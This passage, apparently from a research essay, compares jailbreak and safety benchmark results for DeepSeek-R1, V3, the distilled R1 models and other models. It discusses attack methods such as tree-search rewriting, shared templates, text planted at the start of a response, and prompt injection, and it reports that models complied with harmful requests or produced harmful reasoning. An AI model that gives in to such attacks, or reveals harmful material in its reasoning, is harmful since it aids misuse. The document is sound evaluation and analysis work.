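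For other models, Sabbaghi and colleagues measured how much repeated attempts raise the ASR. When they sent GPT-4o only the most promising prompt for each request, the ASR was between 28% and 42%, depending on which open model they had used to develop the prompts. When they sent all the prompts, it was between 78% and 94%. For Llama 3.1 405B, the ASR rose from 34–56% to 84–96%. For R1 they report only the 100% figure. The variation also weakens the one close comparison that had seemed reliable. At 94%, GPT-4o would have resisted three prompts instead of seven, and a gap of three between it and R1 could easily be due to chance.

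A model with a good deal of safety training can also have an attack success rate of 100%. The same attack reached 100% on R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues had trained specifically to resist a different attack.

Cisco's more recent *Proprietary Problems* gives another reason for caution about rankings based on one kind of attack. It compares single-message attacks with attacks that unfold over a conversation, on 15 models. For eight of the models, the two success rates differed by more than 15 percentage points, and the higher rate was sometimes for single messages and sometimes for conversations. The rate for Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18% with single messages to 73% in conversation, while the rate for Nova Lite fell by 35 points.

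### Did cheap training weaken R1's refusal?

Cisco named three features of DeepSeek's training that might have weakened R1's safeguards: reinforcement learning, distillation, and a chain of thought in which the model evaluates itself. Testing this would have required comparing R1 with the model it was trained from, but Cisco tested no other DeepSeek model. The experiment compared six finished products from five companies, so it can't separate the effect of reasoning training from the effects of everything else the companies did differently.

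Cisco's post also describes DeepSeek's training methods inaccurately. DeepSeek used distillation to make the smaller models from R1's training data, as the post explains, so distillation in this sense can't have damaged R1. The post says that reinforcement learning rewarded accurate intermediate steps, but DeepSeek's rule-based reward checked the final answer and the format.

The Llama result fits the claim least well. Meta did not train Llama cheaply or as a reasoning model, yet the attack succeeded on 96% of prompts, so near-total failure evidently doesn't require anything peculiar to R1's training. That training may still have done harm, since two models can fail for different reasons. The attack was too strong to detect such damage, because when it already succeeds on 96% of prompts for an ordinary chat model, reasoning training can raise the rate by at most four points, however much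 refusal it destroys.

o1-preview counts against the broader idea that reasoning itself makes a model unsafe. Even at the later figure of 56%, it resisted far more often than GPT-4o, from the same company. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, found that giving o1-preview and o1-mini more time to reason made a variety of attacks less successful, in many cases driving the success rate towards zero, though with important exceptions. They did this without training the models against the attacks they studied. But OpenAI had already given the o1 models extensive safety training, and extra reasoning may help only a model that has learned to use it for this purpose. The experiment varied how long a finished model thinks, which is a different thing from how its developer trained it to think.

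There is a better case for Cisco's suggestion than the one in the post. R1's safety training was brief, and further training on harmless data has weakened refusal in other models, so it would not be surprising if the same had happened here. Safety training also clearly affects how often this attack succeeds. Sabbaghi and colleagues got an ASR of 88% on Llama 3 8B and 44% on a version with additional training against jailbreaks, which is a proper comparison between a model and the one it was trained from. R1 and o1-preview were similar in reasoning ability, but o1-preview, whose developer had invested more in safety, resisted the attack much better.

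But most of this supports the view that DeepSeek did too little safety training, rather than the view that its reasoning methods removed refusal. A reader commenting on Cisco's post objected to the word "compromised" and suggested that DeepSeek had simply put little emphasis on safety. TweakTown's *DeepSeek AI found to be stunningly vulnerable to jailbreaking* quotes a similar remark to WIRED by Cisco vice-president DJ Sampath, that "the investment has perhaps not gone into thinking through" what safety a model needs. The test fits the claim reasonably well, without proving it, if "cheap" means that DeepSeek economized on safety. It provides almost no evidence for or against the other reading, that reinforcement learning or chains of thought damaged refusal.

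Filters may also account for some of the gap. The two open-weight models had the highest rates, and Sabbaghi and colleagues tested Llama without Llama Guard, Meta's separate filter. They describe o1-preview and Claude as having stricter moderation mechanisms, and Cisco credited o1's resistance to its "model guardrails". Cisco did not say whether it ran R1's weights itself or used a service, or what filters were used with the closed models.

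The paper repeats Cisco's judgement that R1 lacks robust guardrails but omits the sentence about cost-efficient training. The practical finding doesn't depend on that sentence. A company that deployed R1 in early 2025 without its own filters was relying on a model that an inexpensive automated attack could get to comply with almost any harmful request.

### A retest by type of attack

Cisco's post did not give results for direct requests or compare kinds of jailbreak. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) do both in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, but for different models. They ran HarmBench on five of the distilled versions of R1, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and not on R1 itself. For comparison, they used the HarmBench paper's scores for 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

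| Type of attack | Distilled R1, 1.5B | Distilled R1, 32B | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 34.4% | 40.0% | 20.9% | 9.7% |
| Templates that people shared online | 30.7% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 2.6% |
| Persuasive rewording | 15.9% | 19.4% | 17.0% | 11.6% |
| Text strings found by search on other models | 32.5% | 39.3% | 22.5% | 22.3% |
| Prompts that a second model writes and revises in a tree search | 36.9% | 52.8% | 55.8% | 57.7% |

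The distilled 32-billion-parameter model complied with direct requests about four times as often as GPT-4 Turbo. Jailbreaks added little to the distilled model's rate, and persuasive rewording halved it. The tree search, the strongest attack in the table, raised GPT-4 Turbo's rate from 10% to 58%, slightly above the distilled model's. The models differ mostly in how they respond to plain requests and crude, well-known templates, and a strong attack like Cisco's hides that difference.

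The overall rates also hide large differences between kinds of request. Averaged over the attacks, the 32-billion-parameter model complied with 78% of contextual requests and 48% of standard ones, but never reproduced copyrighted text. GPT-4 Turbo complied with 32% of contextual requests, 25% of standard ones and 4% of copyright ones. The zero for copyright probably has more to do with how much text a small model can memorize than with refusals, and it lowers the distilled models' overall rates.

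Wu and colleagues found that larger distilled models were easier to attack. The difference was clearest for an attack that uses the model's own weights to search for effective text, which succeeded 33% of the time on the smallest model and 55% on the largest. The success rate for direct requests rose only from 34% to 40%, which could be due to chance.

Several details in the paper call for caution. The text of one version says that the tree search often succeeded less than 1% of the time on DeepSeek's models, but the table in that version lists rates of 37% to 53%. For another attack, absent from the table above, one version gives 39.4% and 33.8% for the two GPT-4 models and another gives 22.5% and 22.3%. The lower pair looks like a copying error because it is identical to the scores for transferred text strings. The paper also reports no successes against the DeepSeek models in the chemical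 and biological category, which seems to conflict with its printed example of a distilled model answering a request about making a banned pesticide. Some of the sample responses begin partway through a chain of thought, so the judge may have scored reasoning as well as final answers.

Wu and colleagues' explanations are weaker than their measurements. One version attributes the pattern of resistance to DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. R1 has that design, but the distilled models are ordinary Qwen and Llama networks. Wu and colleagues also suggest that DeepSeek's models had less safety training than OpenAI's, which is more plausible. However, they did not test the Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek started from, so distillation may have produced the 40% compliance with direct requests, or the starting model may already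 have complied nearly as often.

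## DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3

Cisco tested no other DeepSeek model, so its 100% figure for R1 has no baseline from the same company. The natural baseline is DeepSeek-V3, the company's chat model. DeepSeek trained both models from V3-Base, so they share an architecture and pre-training text. If R1 complies with harmful requests more often than V3, the cause must be what DeepSeek did after pre-training, or the fact that R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers.

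### What else differed between the two models

DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 separately from the same base model, V3-Base, and the training differed in several ways. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on 1.5 million examples to make V3, nearly twice as many as it used for R1. An older chat model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote the responses in V3's examples of creative writing, role-play and simple questions, and people checked them.

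DeepSeek wanted V3 to have R1's accuracy in mathematics, code and logic but give shorter responses. It trained specialist models on a mixture of ordinary responses and responses from an internal R1 model, then used the specialists to write V3's training examples in these subjects. V3 therefore had some reasoning training too. If such training weakens refusal, it may have weakened V3's as well, and comparing V3 with R1 would understate the effect.

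R1's fine-tuning data was weighted far more heavily toward reasoning. General examples, the only kind likely to include refusals, made up 22% of the examples but averaged only 1,420 tokens, against 6,094 for mathematics and 7,436 for code. Multiplying the counts by the average lengths shows that only about 6% of the tokens came from general examples.

It is unclear which model had more safety training. R1's training included a brief stage with a safety reward. The V3 report describes reinforcement learning on coding, mathematics, writing, role-playing and question answering, and mentions no safety reward. But V3 may have had one, since DeepSeek based R1's general rewards on the methods and prompts it had used for V3.

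### HarmBench with and without the filter

In the safety appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo and colleagues compare R1 with V3 on HarmBench, with and without the filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service. The score is the percentage of responses the judge rated safe. For R1, they scored the answer both alone and together with the chain of thought.

| Model | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
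| V3 | 67.0 | 96.0 |
| R1, reasoning hidden | 58.0 | 96.3 |
| R1, reasoning shown | 35.0 | 89.3 |

Without the filter, R1 with its reasoning shown is 32 points below V3. The middle row splits that gap in two:

$$67.0 - 35.0 = (67.0 - 58.0) + (58.0 - 35.0) = 9 + 23$$

Nine points of the difference come from R1's answers, and 23 come from responses in which the judge objected only to the reasoning. V3 has no separate chain of thought, so the nine points are the like-for-like comparison. They are also less certain than the 23, because with 300 or 400 prompts, sampling error alone is about 7 or 8 points either way.

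On five of the six public benchmarks in the appendix, all except HarmBench, R1 scored within three points of V3, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. All their scores on these five were above 93, as were 17 of the 20 scores for other companies' models, which suggests that the tests are too easy to separate R1 from V3. Guo and colleagues give only one score per model on each of the five and use it in both the filtered and the unfiltered average, so the drop in R1's average from 95.0 to 85.9 without the filter is entirely due to HarmBench.

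### Song lyrics and the change of judge

Guo and colleagues attribute R1's low HarmBench score to questions about intellectual property. In their example, R1 did not refuse a request for the lyrics of a Louis Armstrong song. The size of the copyright subset limits how much of the low score these questions can explain.

HarmBench has 400 text requests, 100 of which concern copyright. DeepSeek does not say how many it used, and researchers often run only part of the benchmark. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), a paper on collecting jailbreaks from real conversations, bases its main results on 159 of the standard requests. All ten HarmBench scores in DeepSeek's table match a whole number of responses out of 300, and GPT-4o's score of 72.7 is impossible with 400. DeepSeek may have left out a subset or averaged the scores for the three subsets. In either case, copyright could count for a third of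 the score instead of a quarter.

The table shows the minimum share of non-copyright requests that produced unsafe responses, assuming that every response to a copyright request was unsafe.

| Model, without filter | All requests | Others, if copyright is a quarter | Others, if copyright is a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 33% | 11% | 0% |
| R1, reasoning hidden | 42% | 23% | 13% |
| R1, reasoning shown | 65% | 53% | 48% |

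Even on the assumption most favourable to DeepSeek, R1 produced something unsafe for about half of the requests unrelated to copyright when the judge could see its reasoning. Requests for lyrics cannot explain that result, though they could explain the nine-point gap in answers, which is only 27 responses out of 300 or 36 out of 400. Finding out whether they do would require separate scores for each subset.

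Guo and colleagues found HarmBench's own judge, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, unreliable and replaced it with GPT-4o. The change may well have improved the verdicts, but it means these scores should not be compared with HarmBench results from other studies.

The change matters most for copyright. Mazeika and colleagues chose not to use language models to judge these responses, because an imitation of a song is hard to tell from an attempt to reproduce it. Their program breaks the original text into overlapping chunks and looks for close matches in the response, so a model that gets the lyrics wrong passes. DeepSeek's account suggests that the company counted R1's failure to refuse as unsafe in itself, so R1 would probably have scored better under the official rule.

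### DeepSeek's in-house questions

DeepSeek's in-house test of 1,120 questions avoids the copyright problem almost entirely. It covers 28 topics, with the same 20 questions on each in Chinese and English. GPT-4o labelled each response as unsafe, safe, or a rejection, with a safe response defined as one that engages with the question and warns about the risks. People checked a sample of the labels and agreed with more than 95% of them.

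| Unsafe responses, without filter | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and prejudice | 20.3% | 19.7% |
| Illegal and criminal behaviour | 17.3% | 28.9% |
| Harmful behaviour | 17.5% | 32.5% |
| Moral and ethical issues | 13.1% | 16.9% |
| All questions | 17.6% | 25.2% |

Chance alone would produce an overall gap this large only about once in 500 tests, even if the translations add no information and the test effectively has 560 questions. The gap comes mostly from questions about crime and harm to people, and the two models do not differ on discrimination. Guo and colleagues' claim that R1 did exceptionally well on illegal behaviour is true only with the filter. Without it, R1's rate of 28.9% was the highest of the six models they tested.

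V3 rejected 8.1% of the questions and R1 5.6%, while OpenAI's o1 rejected 50.4%. Most of the two DeepSeek models' safe responses were cautious answers rather than refusals, so counting only refusals as safe would have made both models look almost equally unsafe.

DeepSeek then translated the test into 50 languages. This time each safe response earned five points, each rejection four and each unsafe response none. Without the filter, V3 got 75.3% of the available points and R1 got 74.2%. Applying the same scoring to the original results in Chinese and English gives about 81% for V3 and 74% for R1. V3's lead shrank from about seven percentage points to one across the wider set of languages because only V3 did worse there. One possible reason is that R1 often reasons in English when the question is in another language, which may help it apply what it learned about safety in English.

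### DeepSeek's jailbreak test

DeepSeek collected 2,232 jailbreak templates and randomly combined them with its in-house questions. Without the filter, the jailbreaks raised V3's unsafe rate from 17.6% to 36.4% and R1's from 25.2% to 85.9%, widening the gap between the models from about 8 points to about 50. R1's rejection rate fell to 1.9%.

Guo and colleagues rate R1's built-in safety as moderate, similar to GPT-4o's. That is fair for the plain questions, on which GPT-4o had an unsafe rate of 22.0%, but not for the jailbreaks, on which its rate was 30.4%. They also suggest that open models do worse against jailbreaks because people run them without filters. Yet Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 72B had a jailbreak rate of 29.7%, slightly below GPT-4o's. The lack of a filter does not make a model as easy to jailbreak as R1, so most of R1's weakness must lie in the model itself.

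DeepSeek did not specify whether the judge saw R1's reasoning in the in-house tests. If the judge did, the reasoning could account for part of R1's excess over V3, as it did on HarmBench. That could matter a good deal for the plain questions, but it is less likely to explain a gap of 50 points.

### What the filter does, and for whom

When a user's message matches DeepSeek's keyword list, V3 reviews the exchange against eleven safety standards, and the service withdraws any reply that fails. The standards cover areas that include advice on crime, invasions of privacy, dangerous medical claims and breaches of local law. One also includes a warning to V3 that a user may have manipulated the model.

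This removed most of the unsafe HarmBench responses from both models, along with the difference between their answers. A tester who used DeepSeek's own service with the reasoning hidden would have scored R1 at 96.3 and V3 at 96.0 and concluded that reasoning training had not reduced safety.

The filter worked better on jailbreaks than on plain questions, perhaps because the jailbreak templates contain suspicious wording. With the filter, R1's unsafe rate was 4.3% on jailbreaks and 8.5% on plain questions. The filter also blocked many replies. R1's rejection rate on the plain in-house questions rose from 5.6% to 27.3%, and on the jailbroken ones it reached 87.3%. Since the in-house set contains only risky questions, these figures do not show how many harmless conversations the filter interrupts.

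The downloaded weights include no part of this system. Guo and colleagues advise companies that deploy R1 to build a similar one, and they published the instructions they give to V3. Companies can do this, though V3 is expensive to run as a reviewer. People who download R1 to misuse it have no reason to install a filter. They can also read the chain of thought, so 35.0 is a more relevant figure for them than 58.0.

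### HarmBench again, without copyright

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025), a broad study of how R1 reasons, tested both models on 200 HarmBench requests from six categories that do not include copyright. Meta's Llama Guard classified 18.0% of V3's responses and 30.0% of R1's as harmful. Copyright alone therefore cannot explain the gap that DeepSeek found.

The percentages for each category correspond to the following numbers of harmful responses.

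| Category | Requests | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, drugs | 28 | 1 | 13 |
| Cybercrime | 40 | 14 | 17 |
| Misinformation | 34 | 17 | 20 |
| Other illegal activities | 58 | 2 | 7 |
| General harm | 21 | 1 | 2 |
| Harassment | 19 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 200 | 36 | 60 |

Half of the overall difference comes from the 28 requests about weapons and drugs, where the difference is far too large to be chance. On the remaining 172 requests, R1 gave 47 harmful responses and V3 gave 35, a difference that could easily be chance. On this evidence, R1 has a severe weakness on weapons and drugs that V3 lacks, and the two models are otherwise hard to tell apart.

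V3 also did poorly, giving harmful responses to half of the requests for misinformation and a third of those about cybercrime. Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller chat model from Google, gave one harmful response in the entire test. V3 had some reasoning training, but its results seem more likely to be due to DeepSeek not having trained it to refuse these requests.

The team also had R1 rewrite the requests as jailbreaks and sent the results to four models. The attack success rate was 72.5% for R1, 66.0% for V3, 73.0% for Gemma and 76.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma was about as vulnerable as the others, despite its good record on direct requests. The gap between R1 and V3 is again small enough to be chance.

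Marjanović and colleagues give both of the usual explanations for R1's results. They call the results unsurprising because R1 has not had extensive safety training, and they also suggest that the gap between R1 and V3 raises questions about reasoning training.

### Tests in which R1 did better

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, ran several larger tests on the same pair, with GPT-4o as the judge. R1 did better on some tests and V3 on others.

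| Test | Prompts | V3 unsafe | R1 unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench: requests that break laws or company policies | 5,694 | 61.2% | 48.4% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 377 | 85.4% | 92.6% |
| Misuse of a tool that runs code | 500 | 17.8% | 50.4% |
| Acting as the attacker in a simulated phishing conversation | 200 | 100% | 100% |
| WildGuard: jailbreaks | 810 | 84.6% | 73.9% |

R1 was clearly safer than V3 on AIR-Bench, which covers 314 categories of risk, but clearly less safe on two of the three cybersecurity tests. On the jailbreaks, R1 had the lowest attack success rate of the four open models, though one of its distilled versions was within a percentage point of it. A second table in Zhou and colleagues' paper implies a rate of 66.8% for R1's answers to the same jailbreaks, so R1's exact rate is uncertain, but it is lower than V3's either way. Zhou and colleagues also saw cases in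 which R1 identified the danger while reasoning and then gave a fairly safe answer.

R1 complied more often than V3 in the cybersecurity tests, but it did not refuse fewer harmless requests. On the harmless prompts of XSTest, V3 complied fully with 98.0% and R1 with 96.0%. Both models refuse so few harmless requests that over-refusal matters little in this comparison.

An unsafe response from R1 may also be more useful to the person asking, which a success rate doesn't measure because it counts all harmful answers equally, however skilful they are. Zhou and colleagues took the AIR-Bench requests on which both models had given unsafe responses and scored those responses with two reward models trained to rate helpfulness. R1's responses scored higher. In the phishing conversations, another language model rated the attacker's skill from 0 to 5 and gave R1 an average of 2.89, compared with 2.17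 for V3.

### The Chinese-language evaluation

In Chinese, too, the ranking depended on the task. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei et al., 2025) used a benchmark based on the Chinese government's safety standard for generative AI services. V3 correctly answered 84.2% of the multiple-choice questions about which content is risky, and R1 71.4%. On risky questions that a model should decline, R1 declined 67.6% and V3 59.8%. The share of responses that caused actual harm, by the benchmark's definition, was 0% for R1 and 0.43% for V3.

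So R1 was worse at labelling risky content and better at declining to discuss it. Some of its multiple-choice errors may come from the format of its answers. In one printed example, R1 responded to a yes-or-no question about a disputed reef by stating China's official position, without choosing either option. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a safe response, but it would presumably count as wrong in a test of accuracy. R1's accuracy fell furthest below V3's in the category that includes such questions, at 64.9% against 92.0%.

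The benchmark follows the regulator's priorities, which include discrimination, political values and commercial violations. It mainly measures whether the two models avoid sensitive subjects, and their harm rates are too close to zero to rank them on how often they give dangerous help.

### Harmful content in the reasoning

DeepSeek's 23-point figure is the largest published estimate of how much R1's reasoning adds to the harm in its answers. Zhou and colleagues instead had the judge score the chain of thought on its own. R1's reasoning was less safe than its answers in all four tests where they did this. On AIR-Bench, 51.6% of the answers were safe, compared with 48.5% of the chains of thought. The gap was 3 points for cyberattacks, 11 for the misuse of code tools and 14 for the jailbreaks.

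They describe two ways this happens. In some responses, R1 works through harmful material and refuses only at the end. The refusal then does little good, because the reader already has the material. In others, R1 flags the problem early and works toward a harmless answer, mentioning some general facts about the subject along the way. A judge may mark both as unsafe, although the second kind reveals little. Some of the 23 points may come from these milder responses, but DeepSeek published no breakdown that would show how many.

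DeepSeek trained R1 with a safety reward that covered its chain of thought as well as its answers, but this brief stage of training was evidently not enough to make the reasoning as safe as the answers.

### Why the tests disagree

Much of the disagreement between studies that used plain requests comes from the subjects those requests covered. R1 does worse than V3 on weapons and drugs, crime, physical harm and cybersecurity. It does about as well as V3 on discrimination and harassment, and it declines more often on topics that concern Chinese regulators. A benchmark made up mostly of technical requests will therefore make R1 look much worse than V3, while one that covers hundreds of policy categories may make it look better. R1 may tend to solve technical requests because they resemble the problems that made up much of its training data, but none of these studies tested this.

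The jailbreak results look contradictory until they are side by side.

| Kind of jailbreak | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Templates joined to questions at random (Guo and colleagues) | 36.4% | 85.9% |
| Rewritings by R1 (Marjanović and colleagues) | 66.0% | 72.5% |
| The WildGuard set (Zhou and colleagues) | 84.6% | 73.9% |

R1's rate stays between about 70% and 90%, while V3's ranges from 36% to 85%. The requests and judges also differ, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, the simplest reading is that almost any kind of jailbreak works on R1, while V3 resists fixed templates but not more varied rewordings. Wu and colleagues' results for a distilled R1 model and GPT-4 Turbo fit the same pattern.

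The studies also define unsafe responses differently. On AIR-Bench, Zhou and colleagues counted a response as safe only if it gave no help with the request. DeepSeek's in-house judge accepted answers that came with suitable warnings, and the Chinese benchmark found almost no harm. These different standards are probably the main reason that V3's unsafe rate on plain requests is 61% in one study and under 1% in another.

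These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasoning training. On direct requests, R1's answers were worse than V3's by 8 to 12 points in three tests and better by 13 in a fourth. Where R1 was worse, reasoning training may have weakened the tendency to refuse that it would otherwise have learned, or DeepSeek may have given it fewer examples of refusing. V3's failures support the second explanation, because they show that DeepSeek could release a chat model that often complied with harmful requests.

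### The next versions of the pair

DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, compared the new versions on 120 new requests modelled on HarmBench's. V3 complied with 30.8% and R1 with 30.0%. On 96 jailbreaks, the attack success rate was 66.7% for V3 and 39.6% for R1, so the reasoning model was now clearly safer. However, the team accessed DeepSeek's models partly through the company's own service, whose filter may have affected some results.

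R1's reasoning also looked better than in the earlier tests. A language model flagged harmful content in the reasoning for 6.7% of the plain requests. It also found that R1 had recognized the request as controversial every time, yet about a third of the answers were still detailed enough to be dangerous.

The team then tested V3.1, a single DeepSeek model that can answer with or without a chain of thought. Because the weights are the same in both modes, this comparison separates the effect of writing out the reasoning from any effect of training. V3.1 complied with 28.3% of the plain requests without reasoning and 26.7% with it. For jailbreaks the rates were 34.4% and 25.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison gives no evidence that reasoning before answering makes a model more compliant.

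The jailbreak results suggest that DeepSeek made R1 safer, but on weapons and drugs, the subject where the two models had differed most, the gap seems to have closed because V3 got worse. Marjanović and colleagues found that the original R1 gave harmful responses to 46% of requests about weapons and drugs, and the original V3 to 4%. In the later test, the rates were 40% for R1 and 45% for V3. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different requests and judges.

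## The distilled R1 models against the models they started from

Comparing R1 with V3 can't show what reasoning training does to a model that already refuses, because neither was trained from such a model. The six distilled versions of R1 allow a closer test, and the one that started as a finished chat model gives the most direct evidence of how much distillation reduces refusal. That evidence is useful only if testers compare the distilled model with the one it started from, and some haven't done so.

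### The recipe and the six start models

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the team trained each smaller model for two to three epochs, or passes through the full set of roughly 800,000 examples. Each update used 64 examples, so an epoch took about 12,600 updates and the whole training took 25,000 to 38,000. The team did not follow this with reinforcement learning. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, started at a different value for each model and fell to a tenth of that value during training.

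| Distilled model | Start model | Kind | Initial learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Base | 0.00010 |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Base | 0.00008 |
| Qwen 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Base | 0.00007 |
| Qwen 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Base | 0.00006 |
| Llama 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 0.00005 |
| Llama 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Instruct | 0.00002 |

Of the six distilled R1 models, only the 70B version started from an instruct model, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The other five started from base models, which have no full refusal training for distillation to remove.

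DeepSeek's paper makes it easy to mistake which models the distilled ones started from. Its table labels all the starting models "Base Model", including the Llama instruct model, and its introduction compares the distilled models with their "original instruction-tuned counterparts". A tester might then compare the distilled Qwen 14B with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. But DeepSeek trained the first and Alibaba trained the second, separately, from the same base model, just as DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 from a shared base. Comparing the two Qwen models therefore shows which training produced the safer model, but it doesn't show what distillation removed.

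### The 70B model and its true start model

Zhou and colleagues ran the same tests on the distilled 70B model and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as on R1 and V3. The table also includes their test of prompt injection, which uses planted instructions meant to override the ones the model is supposed to follow.

| Test | Prompts | Llama 3.3 70B unsafe | Distilled 70B unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench: requests that break laws or company policies | 5,694 | 47.1% | 54.0% |
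| Help with cyberattacks | 377 | 72.9% | 77.7% |
| Misuse of a tool that runs code | 500 | 29.6% | 56.8% |
| Acting as the attacker in a simulated phishing conversation | 200 | 96.0% | 100% |
| WildGuard: jailbreaks | 810 | 82.1% | 74.6% |
| Prompt injection | 251 | 25.1% | 39.0% |

Distillation nearly doubled the unsafe rate for misuse of the code tool and raised it by seven points on AIR-Bench. Both increases are far too large to be due to chance, but the increase for cyberattacks could easily be. The distilled model did better on jailbreaks than the model it started from, and that difference is also unlikely to be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues conclude that distillation compromised safety "consistently in all the safety tests", which is true of their four benchmarks of undisguised requests but not of the jailbreaks.

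The AIR-Bench results vary by subject much as they do for R1 and V3. The starting model was more than 20 points safer in categories such as security risks, while the distilled model was 11 points safer on hate and toxicity. Direct prompt injection succeeded 33.7% of the time on the distilled model, compared with 15.8% on the starting model. Indirect injection succeeded 58.2% of the time on both.

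The distilled model complied fully with 94.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, compared with 96.8% for the start model, a difference of five prompts. Distillation therefore did not make the model more willing to answer everything. But the distilled model's unsafe responses were somewhat more useful to an attacker. In the phishing conversations, its average score for skill was 1.96 out of 5, compared with 1.61 for the start model.

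In the one pair where the starting model had full refusal training, distillation weakened safety moderately on a broad set of requests and severely on one technical task. The starting model already gave unsafe responses to nearly half of the AIR-Bench requests before DeepSeek trained it.

### The Huawei study and its ranking

Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) blame distillation more strongly in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, a larger study from Huawei. They tested 32 open-weight models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters, on about 22,000 prompts from AdvBench, XSTest, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT. About 95% of the prompts came from versions of the last two sets that include requests rewritten with 56 types of jailbreak.

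The team also tried to steer the models by adding weaker or stronger text that encourages compliance, either at the end of the user's prompt or at the start of the model's response. Adding it to the response is possible only where the user controls how the response begins. Anyone who runs open weights has that control, and so do customers of some commercial services.

Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, labeled each response nine times, and the majority label was used. For reasoning models, it labeled the chain of thought and the answer separately, and a response counted as unsafe if either was unsafe.

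Taking nine votes reduces random error. For one refusal by a gpt-oss model, Li and colleagues estimate that the judge's label was "safe" about 80% of the time and "controversial" or "unsafe" otherwise. A majority of nine independent votes would go against "safe" only about 2% of the time. But voting can't correct a judge that is wrong more often than right on a given response. If the judge wrongly flagged a harmless chain of thought 60% of the time, a majority of nine would flag it 73% of the time. This matters because Li and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard has a slight tendency to flag reasoning that discusses a harmful request before refusing it.

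The three safest families were gpt-oss (from OpenAI), Qwen3-Next (from Alibaba) and Gemma 3 (from Google). The three weakest were the distilled R1 models, Mistral v0.3 and ByteDance's Seed-OSS. The safest individual models were, in order, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and gpt-oss-120b. All three are reasoning models, so reasoning at length doesn't have to make a model unsafe. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b to reason about written safety policies in its chain of thought, first with examples and then with reinforcement learning that used a safety judge. DeepSeek's distilled models had no comparable safety training.

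Li and colleagues ranked the models by their worst results, taking each model's highest ASR under any condition for each of the five prompt sets and averaging the five figures. A model can therefore rank low even if it rarely complies with direct requests. One Seed-OSS model had an ASR of 0.6% until the team planted text at the start of its responses, which raised it to 96.5%. Models that can switch their reasoning on and off also had more chances to produce a bad result, because the team tested them in both modes. The gpt-oss models did best despite this.

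Li and colleagues suggest that the differences between families may reflect how much each developer invested in safety. That is plausible for the distilled R1 models, but their place near the bottom does not show how much of their weakness came from distillation and how much was already present in the models they started from.

### The rise from 7.9% to 58.6%

The study's main evidence about distillation comes from five pairs of models. The most striking result is for the 70B Llama pair on AdvBench, with text added to the end of the prompt. The attack success rate (ASR) was 7.9% (about 41 of 520 prompts) for the model that Li and colleagues treated as the start model and 58.6% (about 305) for the distilled one.

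However, they used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the start model, and DeepSeek's table gives Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a later release. If $x$ is the ASR that Llama 3.3 would have had in this test, the gap splits into two parts:

$$58.6 - 7.9 = (58.6 - x) + (x - 7.9)$$

Only the first part can be an effect of distillation, because the second is a difference between two of Meta's models. If Llama 3.3 resisted this attack about as well as Llama 3.1 did, distillation accounts for almost all of the 51 points. If its ASR was 40%, distillation accounts for 19 points. Li and colleagues do not report a figure for Llama 3.3, so the size of the effect is unknown.

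Even the first part does not measure willingness to help alone. The distilled model writes a chain of thought and neither Llama model does, so the judge has a second chance to find something unsafe. It still seems likely that distillation made the model less safe, since Zhou and colleagues found that it did worse than Llama 3.3 on undisguised requests. But their results give no reason to expect a sevenfold increase.

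Readers can check the other four pairs against DeepSeek's table in the same way. The last column summarizes how Li and colleagues describe the distilled model's resistance to text added to the prompt.

| Distilled model | Start model in the Huawei study | Start model in DeepSeek's table | Change after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Much worse |
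| Qwen 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | The same | Better |
| Qwen 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | The same | Negligible improvement |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | The same | Negligible improvement |
| Qwen3 8B (May 2025) | Qwen3-8B | Not listed | Better |

In the three pairs with a confirmed start model, distillation did not greatly reduce refusals under this attack. All three start models are base models, which refused little even before distillation. The only large drop in refusals is in the pair with the wrong start model.

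DeepSeek made the Qwen3 8B version later, from the updated R1, so the table doesn't show whether it started from the finished Qwen3-8B or from a base version. The pair is also unusual because Qwen3-8B is already a reasoning model. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* notes that Alibaba made it by distillation from a much larger Qwen model, so each model in the pair learned to reason from a different, stronger model.

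On SORRY-Bench, DeepSeek's version was clearly safer than Qwen3-8B when the stronger text was added to the prompt, with an ASR of 9.0% compared with 16.1%. The two models were about equal when the stronger text was planted in the response, at 37.3% for DeepSeek's version and 36.5% for Qwen3-8B.

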